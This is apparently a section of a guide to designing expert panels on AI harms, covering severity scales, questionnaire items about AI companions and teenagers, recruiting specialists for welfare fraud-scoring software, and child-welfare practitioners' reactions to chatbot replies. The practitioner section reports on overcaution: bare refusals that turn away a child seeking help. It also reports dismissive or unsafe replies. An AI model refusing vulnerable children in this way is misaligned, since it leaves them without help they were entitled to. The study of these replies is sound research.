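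An interval question still does not show which numbers inside the range the panellist thinks are more likely, and the stated confidence may itself be wrong. It also takes four answers instead of one. For a one-off event, organisers can ask for the lowest, highest and best estimates of its probability and leave out the confidence question, because it is hard to say what being 80% confident about a probability would mean. The range still indicates how firmly the panellist holds the best estimate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used this shorter version for the probability that a social science finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study.

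### The severity scale in the 272-expert study

For severity, the panel of 272 used a scale with two sources. Hoffmann and Frase supplied the kinds of harm. They divide harm into tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. They suggest five categories of each: physical harm, financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment on one side, and harmful content, differential treatment and violations of human rights, democratic norms or privacy on the other. They left severity for later work. Simon Mylius, a researcher who was building a tool to classify incident reports, then gave each of the ten categories five levels, as Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes. Saeri and colleagues adapted the result. Four of its ten columns look like this in shortened form:

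| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–1 million | Election interference | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people |
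| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million–10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion–10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The gap between 10 and 100 billion dollars dates from the pilot. "Catastrophic" first began at 10 billion, and the six experts who tried out the questionnaire objected that this was too low. Some AI-related damage had arguably exceeded that already, and writers on global catastrophes tend to set the threshold at 100 billion or more. The team raised the threshold but left the top of "severe" at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion fitted no level. A panellist in the main study asked where to put such a loss. Saeri and colleagues had already noticed the gap, but decided that a sixth level would burden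 panellists too much for the precision it added. They could also have closed the gap without a new level by extending "severe" to 100 billion.

The higher threshold made the financial and physical columns more consistent. If "casualties" means deaths, "severe" begins at 100 deaths or 100 million dollars, which implies a million dollars per death. At the original threshold, "catastrophic" would have begun at a million deaths or 10 billion dollars, which implies only 10,000 dollars per death. The new threshold raises that to 100,000 dollars, closer to the figure for "severe". The researchers probably didn't mean to put a price on a life, but any scale that equates amounts of money with numbers of deaths implies one.

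The intangible columns are harder to match to deaths and injuries. Saeri and colleagues admit that permanent authoritarian rule might belong next to 100 million deaths, not one million. Lower down the scale, election interference is "minor", the same level as a severe injury, and a data breach affecting two million people is at the same level as 900,000 deaths. In the physical column, the second level has no upper limit on the number of people injured, so if chatbots put 50,000 teenagers in hospital and all of them survived, the physical harm would count as minor.

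Mylius offered the levels only as a relative measure within each category, not as equivalent across categories. Yet the 272 experts were told to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible, a rule that relies on equivalence. A panellist who expects a large data breach and no other damage therefore has to answer "severe". The probabilities of catastrophe have the same weakness. One panellist may have answered "catastrophic" because of deaths, another because of financial losses and a third because of the collapse of democracy, and the average combines all three. The researchers warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below the 10% mark.

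Another fault is using a scale meant for single incidents, where a loss of 10,000 dollars is a sensible lower limit, when panellists were judging the worldwide effects of a whole class of risk over five years. One panellist noted that a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations could cause a loss of that size in a single case. Another calculated that if 200 graphic designers on 50,000 dollars a year lost a year's work, the damage would pass a million dollars and count as "substantial". A third gave no points to "minor" harm from competition between AI companies because suicides had already been linked to chatbots, and one death is enough for "substantial". For panellists who reasoned like this, the five-point scale had only three usable points. The six pilot experts had noticed that a threshold at the top of the scale was too low, but the lowest levels stayed the same.

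The scale's ten suggested categories do not include psychological harm, though Hoffmann and Frase mention it as something users could add. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot and withdraws from her friends therefore fits nowhere on the scale unless she is also injured. This may be one reason overreliance ranked only twentieth for severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates incidents on a later version of the scale, has added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and "epistemic harm". It still warns that a scale for single incidents misses harms that build up across many events.

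Harm to AI systems themselves was one of the 24 risks, but none of the scale's ten columns covered it, so the researchers told panellists to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it "where appropriate". The 48 people who had claimed expertise in the subject interpreted this instruction differently. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought that the remaining possibility could involve far more suffering than all factory farming to date. Another also considered the harm to people if society wrongly came to believe that AI systems have welfare. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main results and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the experts thought the risk unimportant.

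Clearer anchors can fix some of this. When Mylius spot-checked his automated ratings, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's, and mismatches were more common where the anchors were words rather than numbers. CSET's human annotators, who worked through about 100 incidents, also disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that disappointing for viewers, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase recommend writing down the boundary between categories, adding borderline examples, trying the definitions on real incidents and then revising them.

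### Vignettes, missing answers and tired panellists

A vignette is a short fictional case that panellists judge in place of an abstract risk. When asked about "emotional dependence", each panellist pictures a different child, but a vignette gives them all the same one. Organisers can also change a single detail and see whether the ratings move. Hoffmann and Frase explain their definitions with a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. In one version the car hits and injures a pedestrian (a harm event), in another the pedestrian jumps aside (a near miss), and in a third the junction is empty (a harm issue). The car's error is the same each time, so if panellists rated the first version as far more serious, they would be rating the outcome more than the error.

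Ratings of a vignette don't show how often such cases occur. A vivid vignette may also make the cases seem more common than they are, so it is safer to ask about frequencies before showing the vignettes. Order can have other effects too, as it did with the steadily harder hacking puzzles. Shuffling the questions for each panellist keeps these effects from biasing all the answers in the same direction, though it doesn't remove them.

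Asking about the same risk twice creates a similar problem. One of the 272 panellists noticed that their estimates changed by about five points between "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations", and wondered how much of this was a habit of shifting by a round number. Across the panel, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk, which is surprisingly uniform for problems as different as fraud and environmental harm. The experts may have believed that mitigations help about equally everywhere, or they may have shifted their answers out of habit. Organisers could test this by showing each scenario to a different half of the panel.

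A "don't know" option means panellists don't have to invent an answer, but they can also use it to avoid hard questions. Saeri and colleagues offered one for their questions on vulnerability and responsibility. Organisers should at least keep "don't know" separate from "no risk", because counting blanks as zero would make the risk look lower than the panel's answers suggest. Asking for a short written reason also helps to show whether the panellist lacks relevant experience ("I have never treated this age group") or the question may be at fault ("nobody could know this").

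Written reasons expose faulty questions more generally, and most of the problems with the severity scale are visible only because panellists explained their numbers. Hemming and Burgman also recommend asking experts why their first belief might be wrong, which can reduce overconfidence. But writing reasons takes time, and the 272-expert questionnaire was already long. For each risk, a panellist could give ten numbers for severity (five levels in two scenarios), 14 for the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of organisation or person, and 14 for the vulnerability of industries. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight risks, so answering every question meant giving roughly 320 numbers. To limit some of the work, Saeri and colleagues asked panellists to pick their top three concerns instead of ranking all 24 risks, because people rank the lower items more or less at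 random. They also avoided splitting the risks into finer categories. The council could ask fewer questions and put the most important ones near the beginning.

### Rewriting a question about AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Suppose the ministry wants to ask a panel, "How risky are AI companions for children?" A panellist could take this to be about deaths, loneliness, sexual content or lost homework time, for toddlers or for seventeen-year-olds. So the ministry first needs to define its terms. "Children" will mean the country's 13- to 17-year-olds who talk to an AI companion at least once a week, and the period will be the calendar year 2027. Panellists will assume that the apps keep their current safeguards, which in this example are a self-declared age and a helpline number that appears when a user mentions suicide. Four items can then replace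 the original question.

**Item 1.** "Of every 100,000 such teenagers, how many will spend at least one night in hospital in 2027 after harming themselves, and would not have done so without the companion's replies? What are your lowest, highest and best estimates, and how confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?"

This replaces "risky" with a countable outcome, and a night in hospital is a clear anchor. The interval shows how unsure each panellist is. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the companion, but hospital records could at least show whether the total number of admissions is compatible with the estimates. The briefing pack should include last year's total for the age group, so that no panellist unknowingly attributes more cases to companions than there were admissions.

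**Item 2.** "Think of a teenager chosen at random from this group. Spread 100 points over the worst effect that the companion will have had on them by the end of 2027."

- 0: no harm
- 1: distress, lost sleep or withdrawal from friends for less than two weeks
- 2: any of these for two weeks or more, without treatment
- 3: treatment by a doctor or therapist, without a night in hospital
- 4: at least one night in hospital, or a permanent injury
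- 5: death

The scale now includes psychological harm and has no gap in the middle. "No harm" is a separate level from mild harm. The word "worst" means that panellists should classify a teenager who suffers several effects by the most severe one. Because the item is about one teenager and not the whole country, a single death elsewhere can't make the lower levels useless. Most panellists will probably put nearly all their points on the lowest levels, so the form should accept decimals.

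**Item 3.** "A thirteen-year-old writes to his AI companion that he would rather stay and talk than go to football practice. It replies that it would be lonely without him. How soon, if at all, should an adult respond?"

- 1: no need to respond
- 2: a parent should talk to him within the week
- 3: a professional should see him within the week
- 4: an adult should step in the same day

This vignette makes "emotional dependence" concrete, and the anchors describe actions that people who work with children know from their jobs. Half the panel could see a version in which the companion instead wishes the boy a good practice. A difference between the two halves' ratings would suggest how much the reply matters, as opposed to the boy's message. Panellists should be able to tick "can't tell from this" and write what else they would need to know, such as whether he has skipped practice before.

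**Item 4.** "Answer item 1 again, but assume that every companion app alerts a trained person within ten minutes whenever a user mentions self-harm."

Panellists now all have the same safeguard in mind, which they did not when the wording was "pragmatic mitigations". The difference between a panellist's answers to items 1 and 4 is their estimate of how many hospital stays the safeguard would prevent. Half the panel should see item 4 first, in case people slightly lower whichever answer they give second.

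Before sending out the questionnaire, the ministry should pilot it by watching a few people answer it while thinking aloud. Someone may well ask whether a night in an emergency department counts as a night in hospital, or whether "such teenagers" includes those who give up their companion in February. The pilot may also show that hardly anyone can answer all four items. An epidemiologist who studies hospital admissions might give a good estimate for item 1 but be unable to answer the item about the boy who skips football.

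## Choosing the specialists

Hardly anyone can answer every item in a questionnaire, so organisers should decide what knowledge each item needs before considering whom to invite. If they start with names, they will probably invite people they already know and may never notice what knowledge is missing. It is safer to list the harms and the people they would affect, write down what someone has to know to judge each harm, enter the available specialists in a table of harms against fields, and then recruit for the empty cells.

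### From harms to people

Suppose the city also wants to buy software that scores every family applying for benefits on the risk of fraud. Caseworkers would investigate the families with the highest scores. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a related system, which picks benefit claims for review. Staff make all the decisions, but the trial has raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

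The council's list of harms should include the harms of being checked as well as false accusations. A month earlier, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the same department had said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, because checking a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation. But a parent who has to find six months of bank statements by Friday may not feel much difference between the two.

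Past cases can help identify the people affected. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, mostly of migrant background, of benefits fraud, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) recounts. The council should also consider people who never appear in the software's records, such as the children of investigated parents and eligible families too frightened to apply.

Judging these harms takes up to four kinds of knowledge. The first is how the system works, including what data it uses and how often it is wrong. The second is how the harm occurs, which here means how a high score can leave someone without food. The third is what the law protects, including whether the city may use an applicant's command of the language as a warning sign. The fourth is what it is like to be affected, including why an innocent parent might leave the city's letters unopened.

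So far, the council has a data scientist from the supplier, a senior caseworker and the city's data-protection lawyer. It enters them in the table and notes whom it would need for the other cells:

| Harm | How the system works | How the harm occurs | What the law protects | What it is like to be affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible family loses its benefit for weeks | Data scientist | Caseworker | *Empty:* welfare lawyer | *Empty:* parents who lost a benefit by mistake |
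| The software flags migrants or women more often | Data scientist | *Empty:* researcher on discrimination | *Empty:* equality lawyer | *Empty:* people from these groups whom the city has investigated |
| Children go without meals or heating | Not needed | *Empty:* child-welfare specialist | Not needed | *Empty:* parents and older children |
| Eligible families stop applying out of fear | Not needed | *Empty:* adviser at a welfare charity | Not needed | *Empty:* families who decided not to apply |
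| Someone leaks a family's address | Data scientist | *Empty:* security specialist | Data-protection lawyer | *Empty:* people hiding from a violent ex-partner |

The three original panellists cover only five of the 16 cells that matter and none in the last column, even though they might have looked like a sensible mix.

### Who answers which question

Few people have more than one of the kinds of knowledge needed, because each takes years to acquire, usually in a different job. For example, law schools teach little about missing data, and few data scientists live on benefits. Jackson and colleagues note that hardly any experts know both AI development and the field in which a harm would occur, and that experts are scarce and costly to consult. A caseworker who grew up in a family on benefits would be valuable in a discussion because she could help caseworkers and claimants understand each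 other, but the council can't count on finding one.

Splitting a question is therefore better than looking for someone who can answer all of it. Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications a year. The data scientist estimates that the software will flag 800 of them, of which 560 will be in order. The caseworker estimates that the city will wrongly suspend payments to one in ten of those 560 families, or 56. The child-welfare specialist estimates that a quarter of the 56 will run short of food. Together, they have estimated that this will happen to 14 families a year, which none of them could have done alone.

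The specialists have to define terms the same way for their estimates to be combined. If the data scientist takes "in order" to mean "no fraud" and the caseworker takes it to mean "no mistakes of any kind", their estimates will cover different families. Errors also compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the last two estimates could each be half or double the true value, the real number could be anywhere from about 4 to 56.

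*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* divided the work among its 272 experts by risk rather than by kind of knowledge. A computer scientist who studied biased algorithms therefore had to judge how exposed hotels and farms were to discrimination by AI, or skip the question.

### Tests of expertise

Organisers commonly judge expertise by years in a role, publications, nomination by peers or the person's own word. More rarely, they test candidates with questions to which they know the answers. Their requirements also vary widely. The 272 experts needed years of relevant work or several research contributions, whereas *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) required only one graduate course in responsible AI or one peer-reviewed paper. Its eight experts were five doctoral students, two master's students and an assistant professor. They only had to check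 the study's scenarios, so the lower requirement may have been adequate.

Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops for 123 specialists in fields such as public health, biosecurity and frog ecology. After introducing themselves, the participants privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten questions each. The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. The correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings was 0.85, and it was high even among strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. But the ratings were a poor guide to how accurately people answered the questions.

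After discussion, the correlation between a person's reputation and their error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, where a negative number means that better-regarded people were more accurate. Five of the six correlations were negative. None was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, too few to detect a modest link. The average of the six, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18, so reputation might account for about 3% of the differences in accuracy. This is very little help to a council choosing between two child-welfare specialists.

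In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull button-pressing task under 15 different incentives. Citations, rank, field and previous work on the topic did not predict greater accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate.

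People may also be too hopeful about subjects they are close to. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts inside and outside their own specialities. Researchers gave a study at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts inside their speciality and 51% of those outside it. The forecasts inside their speciality were also slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. If software developers are similarly hopeful about their own products, the council shouldn't rely on the supplier's data scientist alone to say how often the software fails. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the more accurate of the 25 participants more often remarked that a claim was outside their field, so a panellist who says this may still be a good judge.

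Some credentials seem to help. In the reef study by Hemming and colleagues, people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than those who hadn't, but title, age, employer and recruitment route made no clear difference. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* tested how well people recognise moisture-damaged skin. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those with little work experience. Qualifications and self-confidence significantly affected accuracy, but years of work did not.

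Burgman and colleagues point out that experience is most useful where feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. A caseworker who learns within weeks whether a suspected family had done anything wrong gets some useful feedback, but a policy researcher who predicts the effects of AI five years ahead gets almost none.

Nearly everyone in these comparisons already knew something about the subject, so credentials may still help to screen out people who know nothing about it. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, students and online workers made larger errors than the academics, although they ranked the incentives just as well. Credentials are therefore reasonable as a minimum requirement, but not as a way to rank the people who meet it.

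Burgman and colleagues conclude that organisers have to test judges to find the best ones. DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on one forecast predicted accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts. They used such measures to select the most promising fifth of the students, who then outperformed the academics by 15%. Selecting among the academics produced a smaller improvement.

The test has to resemble the real task. In the replicability study, a 22-question quiz on statistics and research methods did not convincingly predict who would forecast well. The council could instead ask how many of the families that the city investigated last year had done nothing wrong, or use figures from another city's pilot. Nobody can write such a test for what it is like to be investigated, though. Experts may object to being tested less than organisers fear, as only one of the 124 people at Burgman's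 workshops refused to share their estimates.

### Panel size, payment and conflicts of interest

Averaging over more people reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. If every panellist is off by the same shared error b, plus an independent personal error with standard deviation s, the typical error of an average of n people is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the shared error b is 5 percentage points and the individual error s is 10. One person's estimate is then typically off by 11.2 points, the average of five people's by 6.7, of twenty by 5.5 and of a hundred by 5.1. DellaVigna and Pope likewise found that averaging the forecasts of five academics made them much more accurate. So the council would gain more from about five people for each of the four kinds of knowledge, or 20 in all, than from a hundred data scientists.

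Five specialists are a sensible minimum only if they don't all think alike. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared language models' answers with those of six cybersecurity professionals, recruited through the researchers' networks and industry contacts. The six had varied jobs, but people from the same professional networks may well share blind spots, which averaging their answers would not reveal.

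Those six were unpaid, but other panels pay quite well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who forecast the progress and effects of AI. They receive $2,000 a year for monthly surveys, which take the typical expert 44 minutes, and further rewards that depend on accuracy. The Social Science Prediction Platform's panel discourages members from dropping out by paying $200 for the first six months only to those who complete 80% of the surveys (*About the Forecasting Panel*).

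Payment also affects who can take part. The supplier's data scientist and the caseworker can fill in an unpaid questionnaire during working hours, but a mother on benefits may have to pay for childcare. The council should check that a fee won't reduce her benefits, and then pay her.

The data scientist has a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to sell the software. But nobody knows the software better, so they could help to write the briefing pack and answer questions, while an independent data scientist gives the estimates. Officials can have conflicts too. In the answer to UK Parliament, the benefits department cites a commitment to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31, and anyone working towards such a target has a reason to favour software sold as a way to find fraud.

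The five core researchers on the 272-expert study declared no competing interests, but acknowledged that some panellists might work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argued that anonymous, pooled answers limit the influence of any individual's interests. Pooling does limit the influence of one person's interest, but it can't remove the influence of an interest that many panellists share, such as a career that depends on the public taking AI risks seriously. The study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but had no influence on the data or the reporting.

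### Who declines, and when it matters

Most experts who could join a panel don't, and some groups are more likely to take part than others. Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 suitable experts, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. The share was 11% for policy specialists and 3.5% for people in industry. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and has long worried about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents.

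This looks like a serious distortion. Yet when Murphy and colleagues gave the overrepresented groups less weight, the results barely changed. The arithmetic explains why. If group A makes up a share p of the panel but should make up a share q, the panel's average is off by

$$(p - q)(m_A - m_B)$$

where m_A and m_B are the average answers of group A and of everyone else. Even if people with ties to effective altruism gave probabilities 10 points higher than the rest, doubling their share from 14% to 28% would raise the average by only 1.4 points. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, however. The few laboratory employees who answered may hold different views from the many who didn't.

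Skew by sex works the same way. The 272 experts were 68% male. If the panel should have been half male, and men rated severity 0.3 points lower than women on the five-point scale, the average would be only 0.05 points too low. Reweighting to match the people invited doesn't necessarily balance the panel. Murphy's respondents were 78% men before and after reweighting, because 77% of those invited were men. Of the 272 experts, 79% came from Europe or North America. Region probably matters more when a harm depends on local institutions, for example on whether a family can appeal to a working court.

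*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ratings of harm differ between groups of lay people. In the study, 100 Americans each rated the same 150 messages to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful), assuming the chatbot would answer helpfully and accurately. Most of the messages were deliberately borderline. Men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower ratings, and people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones. But all the recorded traits of the raters, including their values and empathy, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed the traits to interact, compared with 27% for the content of the messages.

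Individuals differed more than these figures suggest. The language model GPT-4.1 predicted 50 of a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when given that person's other 100 ratings, compared with 25 points when given the whole group's average ratings instead. People evidently have consistent individual views that can't be inferred from their sex, education and politics, so a panel with the right demographic mix could still lack important points of view.

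The raters disagreed most about messages of moderate to high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. The choice of panel members is therefore likely to matter more for such cases than for obviously harmless ones. Li and colleagues also found that raters gave higher harm ratings to messages involving direct danger, such as harm to children, than to those involving psychological or social harm. Software that scores families for fraud causes a good deal of distress and stigma, but a lay panel might rate these harms fairly low, whatever its mix of men and women. However, the study included no specialists, and nobody in it estimated probabilities.

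The formula also shows when a skewed panel causes a large error. Suppose claimants would rate the severity of a six-week suspension of benefits 4.5 out of 5, while officials would rate it 2.5. If the rating should reflect the claimants' view, a panel made up only of officials would rate it two points too low.

### Should affected people sit on the panel?

People disagree about how much power claimants should have, though few would object to hearing from them. Claimants could sit on the panel, give their views separately or make the decision themselves.

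The argument for giving claimants seats on the panel is that they know things the specialists don't. A parent may explain that families ignore the city's letters because earlier ones contained only threats, which would change the caseworker's estimate of how many innocent families lose their benefits. She can also object when a specialist gets something wrong, which she couldn't do if the panel only read a summary of her views. But one or two parents can't represent thousands of families, and they may defer to the professionals. A parent whose own case is still open also has a conflict of interest, and may be afraid to criticise the officials who will decide it. Having suffered a harm did not by itself qualify anyone to join the panel of 272 experts.

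Separate consultation avoids some of these problems. The council can hear from many more families, in their own languages and with no caseworker in the room. But organisers then decide what to pass on, and the city can ignore it.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, software that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. During development, the city sought advice from a participation council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists formal assessments of the software's effects on privacy and human rights. The city followed recommended practice, as the Pulitzer Center recounts, but a live pilot in 2023 showed that the system was still not fair and effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the software, according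 to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

This is only weak evidence against consultation, since advisers can't measure an error rate the way a pilot can. It is better evidence that citizens' advice and expert assessments can't replace a pilot. The participation council had no power to stop the project and ceased to exist in 2024.

Those who want affected people to decide can point out that specialists have no special authority to say how many families may lose their benefits by mistake to catch fraud. The families at risk have a stronger claim to decide. But other people have a stake too, including the taxpayers who fund the benefits. A majority of claimants might also accept software that treats a minority of them unfairly, which discrimination law is meant to prevent.

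For the fraud software, a mixture of arrangements is probably best. Claimants should help write the list of harms and the severity scale, because a questionnaire drafted before they join may leave out what matters most to them. Several of them should sit on the panel and answer the questions about severity and about how families react to an investigation. The council can consult other claimants separately, and leave questions about error rates to people who can inspect the software. Evidence about accuracy can't settle whether claimants should also have a veto, which is a political question.

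Children are the hardest group to represent on the panel. The World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children* argues that children and young people must be partners in designing the rules that affect them. A fifteen-year-old could tell the council what happened at home after the payments stopped, but a four-year-old can't fill in a questionnaire, so the panel will need someone who has worked with many children of that age.

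## Child-welfare specialists

Several professions work with children in trouble, and each can answer different questions about a chatbot. Suppose a 14-year-old asks the council's homework chatbot what to buy her boyfriend for his 33rd birthday, and it replies with a cheerful list of gifts. The council could show this exchange to five specialists:

| Specialist | What they can judge |
|---|---|
| Social worker | Whether the adults at home are likely to protect the girl, and what a report would set in motion |
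| Child psychologist | How a 14-year-old would take a warning, and whether she would keep talking afterwards |
| Abuse investigator | Whether the details fit a pattern of grooming, and what evidence the city should keep |
| Children's rights lawyer | Whether the relationship is a crime, who has to report it and who may read the conversation |
| Paediatrician | Whether she needs medical care, and how soon |

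None of them can say how often the chatbot would miss such a message. That is a question for the engineer.

### What practitioners saw in chatbot replies

The birthday message comes from *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of how such specialists judge chatbots. The study is based on interviews with 19 people in the United States who work with 8- to 18-year-olds: five social workers, five educators, three researchers, two psychologists, two therapists and two advocates. None was a paediatrician or abuse investigator, although some of the scenarios raised medical questions.

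The researchers wanted realistic messages, so they started from documented harms. One of them studied a collection of American child abuse and neglect cases and an online memorial to children who died after harms such as grooming and cyberbullying. An AI research agent then drafted 100 scenarios, and the team kept 12. They sent each message up to five times to LMArena, a website that returns replies from two randomly assigned models, and picked two replies that differed in some interesting way, such as one refusing while the other answered.

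Each practitioner saw two or three scenarios in a video call of about an hour, so only three to five people on average saw each scenario. Before discussing the replies, they said what problem they thought the child was raising and how someone in their job should respond. They then said whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same. Because the researchers chose the replies for contrast, the study can't show how often chatbots reply badly. The models are also old now, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025.

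Standard safety tests mostly check whether a reply contains forbidden content, such as hateful language or information on self-harm. The list of gifts would pass, yet one practitioner called it "totally dismissive of the underlying concern". In another scenario, a young person mentions a bad grade and then asks which bridges in New York are above a certain height. The names of bridges are usually harmless, but the practitioners feared this child was thinking of suicide.

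Other replies gave advice that would have been sensible in a different family. When a 12-year-old with little food at home asked how to take some from a shop, one reply suggested talking to a parent. A practitioner pointed out that there may be no food because the parent is addicted, and then the conversation could go very badly. Practitioners also objected to replies that went straight to a list of steps without asking the child anything first.

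Even correct information can put a child off seeking help. One practitioner thought the girl with the older boyfriend would never call a sexual assault hotline, because she doesn't see what is happening to her as violence. The same practitioner worried that telling children school staff must report abuse, though true, would frighten them into silence. Another said children back away as soon as someone uses a word like "neglect". Long replies were also a problem, because younger children might stop reading after the first paragraph.

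Many safety tests count a refusal as a success, but the practitioners often saw it as a harm. They reasoned that a child who has always felt alone may finally ask for help, get turned away and conclude that asking is pointless. The next adult who could have helped then never hears about the problem. This is plausible, and Cha and colleagues cite earlier research on why young people delay seeking help, but nobody followed real children after a refusal to see what they did.

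The practitioners didn't want chatbots to answer everything, either. In a scenario about a friend who had taken too many sleeping pills, one practitioner was alarmed that a reply listed drugs and doses. A test that only records whether the chatbot answered would therefore misjudge both cases. A better test would record what the child gets, such as a kind word, a question about what is going on, or the name of someone to contact. A refusal that includes these may be very different from a bare "I can't help with that".

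### Where the practitioners disagreed

In one scenario, a reply told the child to talk to their mother. One practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. They may have been picturing different mothers, one dangerous and one safe, rather than disagreeing about children. Questionnaire organisers can check this by asking what the rating depends on, then writing two versions of the vignette.

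Other disagreements would remain even with more detail. Some practitioners wanted chatbots to name nearby clinics, while others disliked the idea of a child revealing where they live. How much privacy to give up for better help is largely a question of values. To avoid asking a child's age, one practitioner suggested that the chatbot list the options for each age group. Some doubted that withholding information makes much difference when a child can find it with a search engine. Most thought a chatbot should connect children to human help, but one didn't want a general-purpose chatbot to handle these situations at all. Others would accept some support in the moment, such as a breathing exercise, for a child who has nobody else.

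Yu and colleagues (2026) interviewed parents and practitioners about AI companions that play human characters. According to Cha and colleagues, these interviewees also gave conditional answers. For example, their view of a romantic exchange depended on the apparent age gap between the young user and the character. Both teams conclude that evaluators need to consider the context of a conversation, which a filter for forbidden words can't do.

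Judging replies also leaves out harms in which the child never talks to a chatbot. The NSPCC's *Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round* (2025), a report by a British children's charity, describes people using generative AI to bully, sexually harass, groom and extort children. It draws on interviews and a workshop that the consultancy AWO held with child-safety specialists, AI developers and policymakers. The charity also consulted 11 young people aged 13 to 16 and drew on insights from its helpline, Childline. If the council asked a panel only about its own chatbot's replies, the panel would miss the harm to a pupil whose classmates use another product to make fake nude pictures of her.

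### How a child rights impact assessment asks its questions

A child rights impact assessment covers a wider range of harms than a rating of replies does. An organisation using one examines how its product or policy could affect each right in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, including privacy, health, play and protection from violence. The method began as a tool for governments, according to the 5Rights Foundation (2024), and later spread to businesses.

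*Child rights impact assessment* (van der Hof, Challis and colleagues, 2024), a manual that the Dutch government commissioned, sets out the questions in detail. The team doing the assessment first checks whether children can use the service or whether it could affect them in some other way. The team then describes the service, its goals and its benefits for children. Next, it identifies the risks, which the manual sorts into harmful content, children's own conduct, contact with others and commercial pressure, along with risks to health and privacy and from advanced technology. The team then lists its safeguards and decides whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

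For each risk, the team describes what could happen, rates how probable it is, and then rates how bad it would be for the child. The manual's example is a public platform on which children might post a "choking challenge". Most users post nothing of the kind, so the probability is average, but the impact is high because many children could see the video and copy it. The overall risk is high. The team rates each risk as if there were no safeguards, so that an untested filter can't remove a risk from the list. If the team is unsure between two categories, it must choose the higher one.

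van der Hof and colleagues want a broad team with at least the person who commissioned the service, someone technical and a legal or ethical adviser. It should also include knowledge of children's rights and developmental psychology, and the manual calls it necessary to consult children and parents.

These methods were slow to address AI specifically. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024) found that existing tools gave too little practical detail on AI. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for such assessments, prepared that note. UNICEF has since published two documents that help to fill the gap. *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* presents a spreadsheet-based toolbox from 2025 for companies that develop or use digital technology, including AI. *Guidance on AI and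 children*, whose third version appeared in December 2025, sets ten requirements, including safety, privacy, fairness and support for children's best interests. The new version also covers AI companions.

### The Advisy assessment

Child Rights Connect, a network of children's rights organisations, used the UNICEF guidance to assess its own chatbot, Advisy. Advisy answers questions from child human rights defenders, children who campaign for their own or other people's rights, sometimes under governments that punish such campaigning. Anyone can use the chatbot without registering. The network's *Advisy Risk Assessment & Mitigation* (2026) lists 25 risks and measures to prevent or reduce each one.

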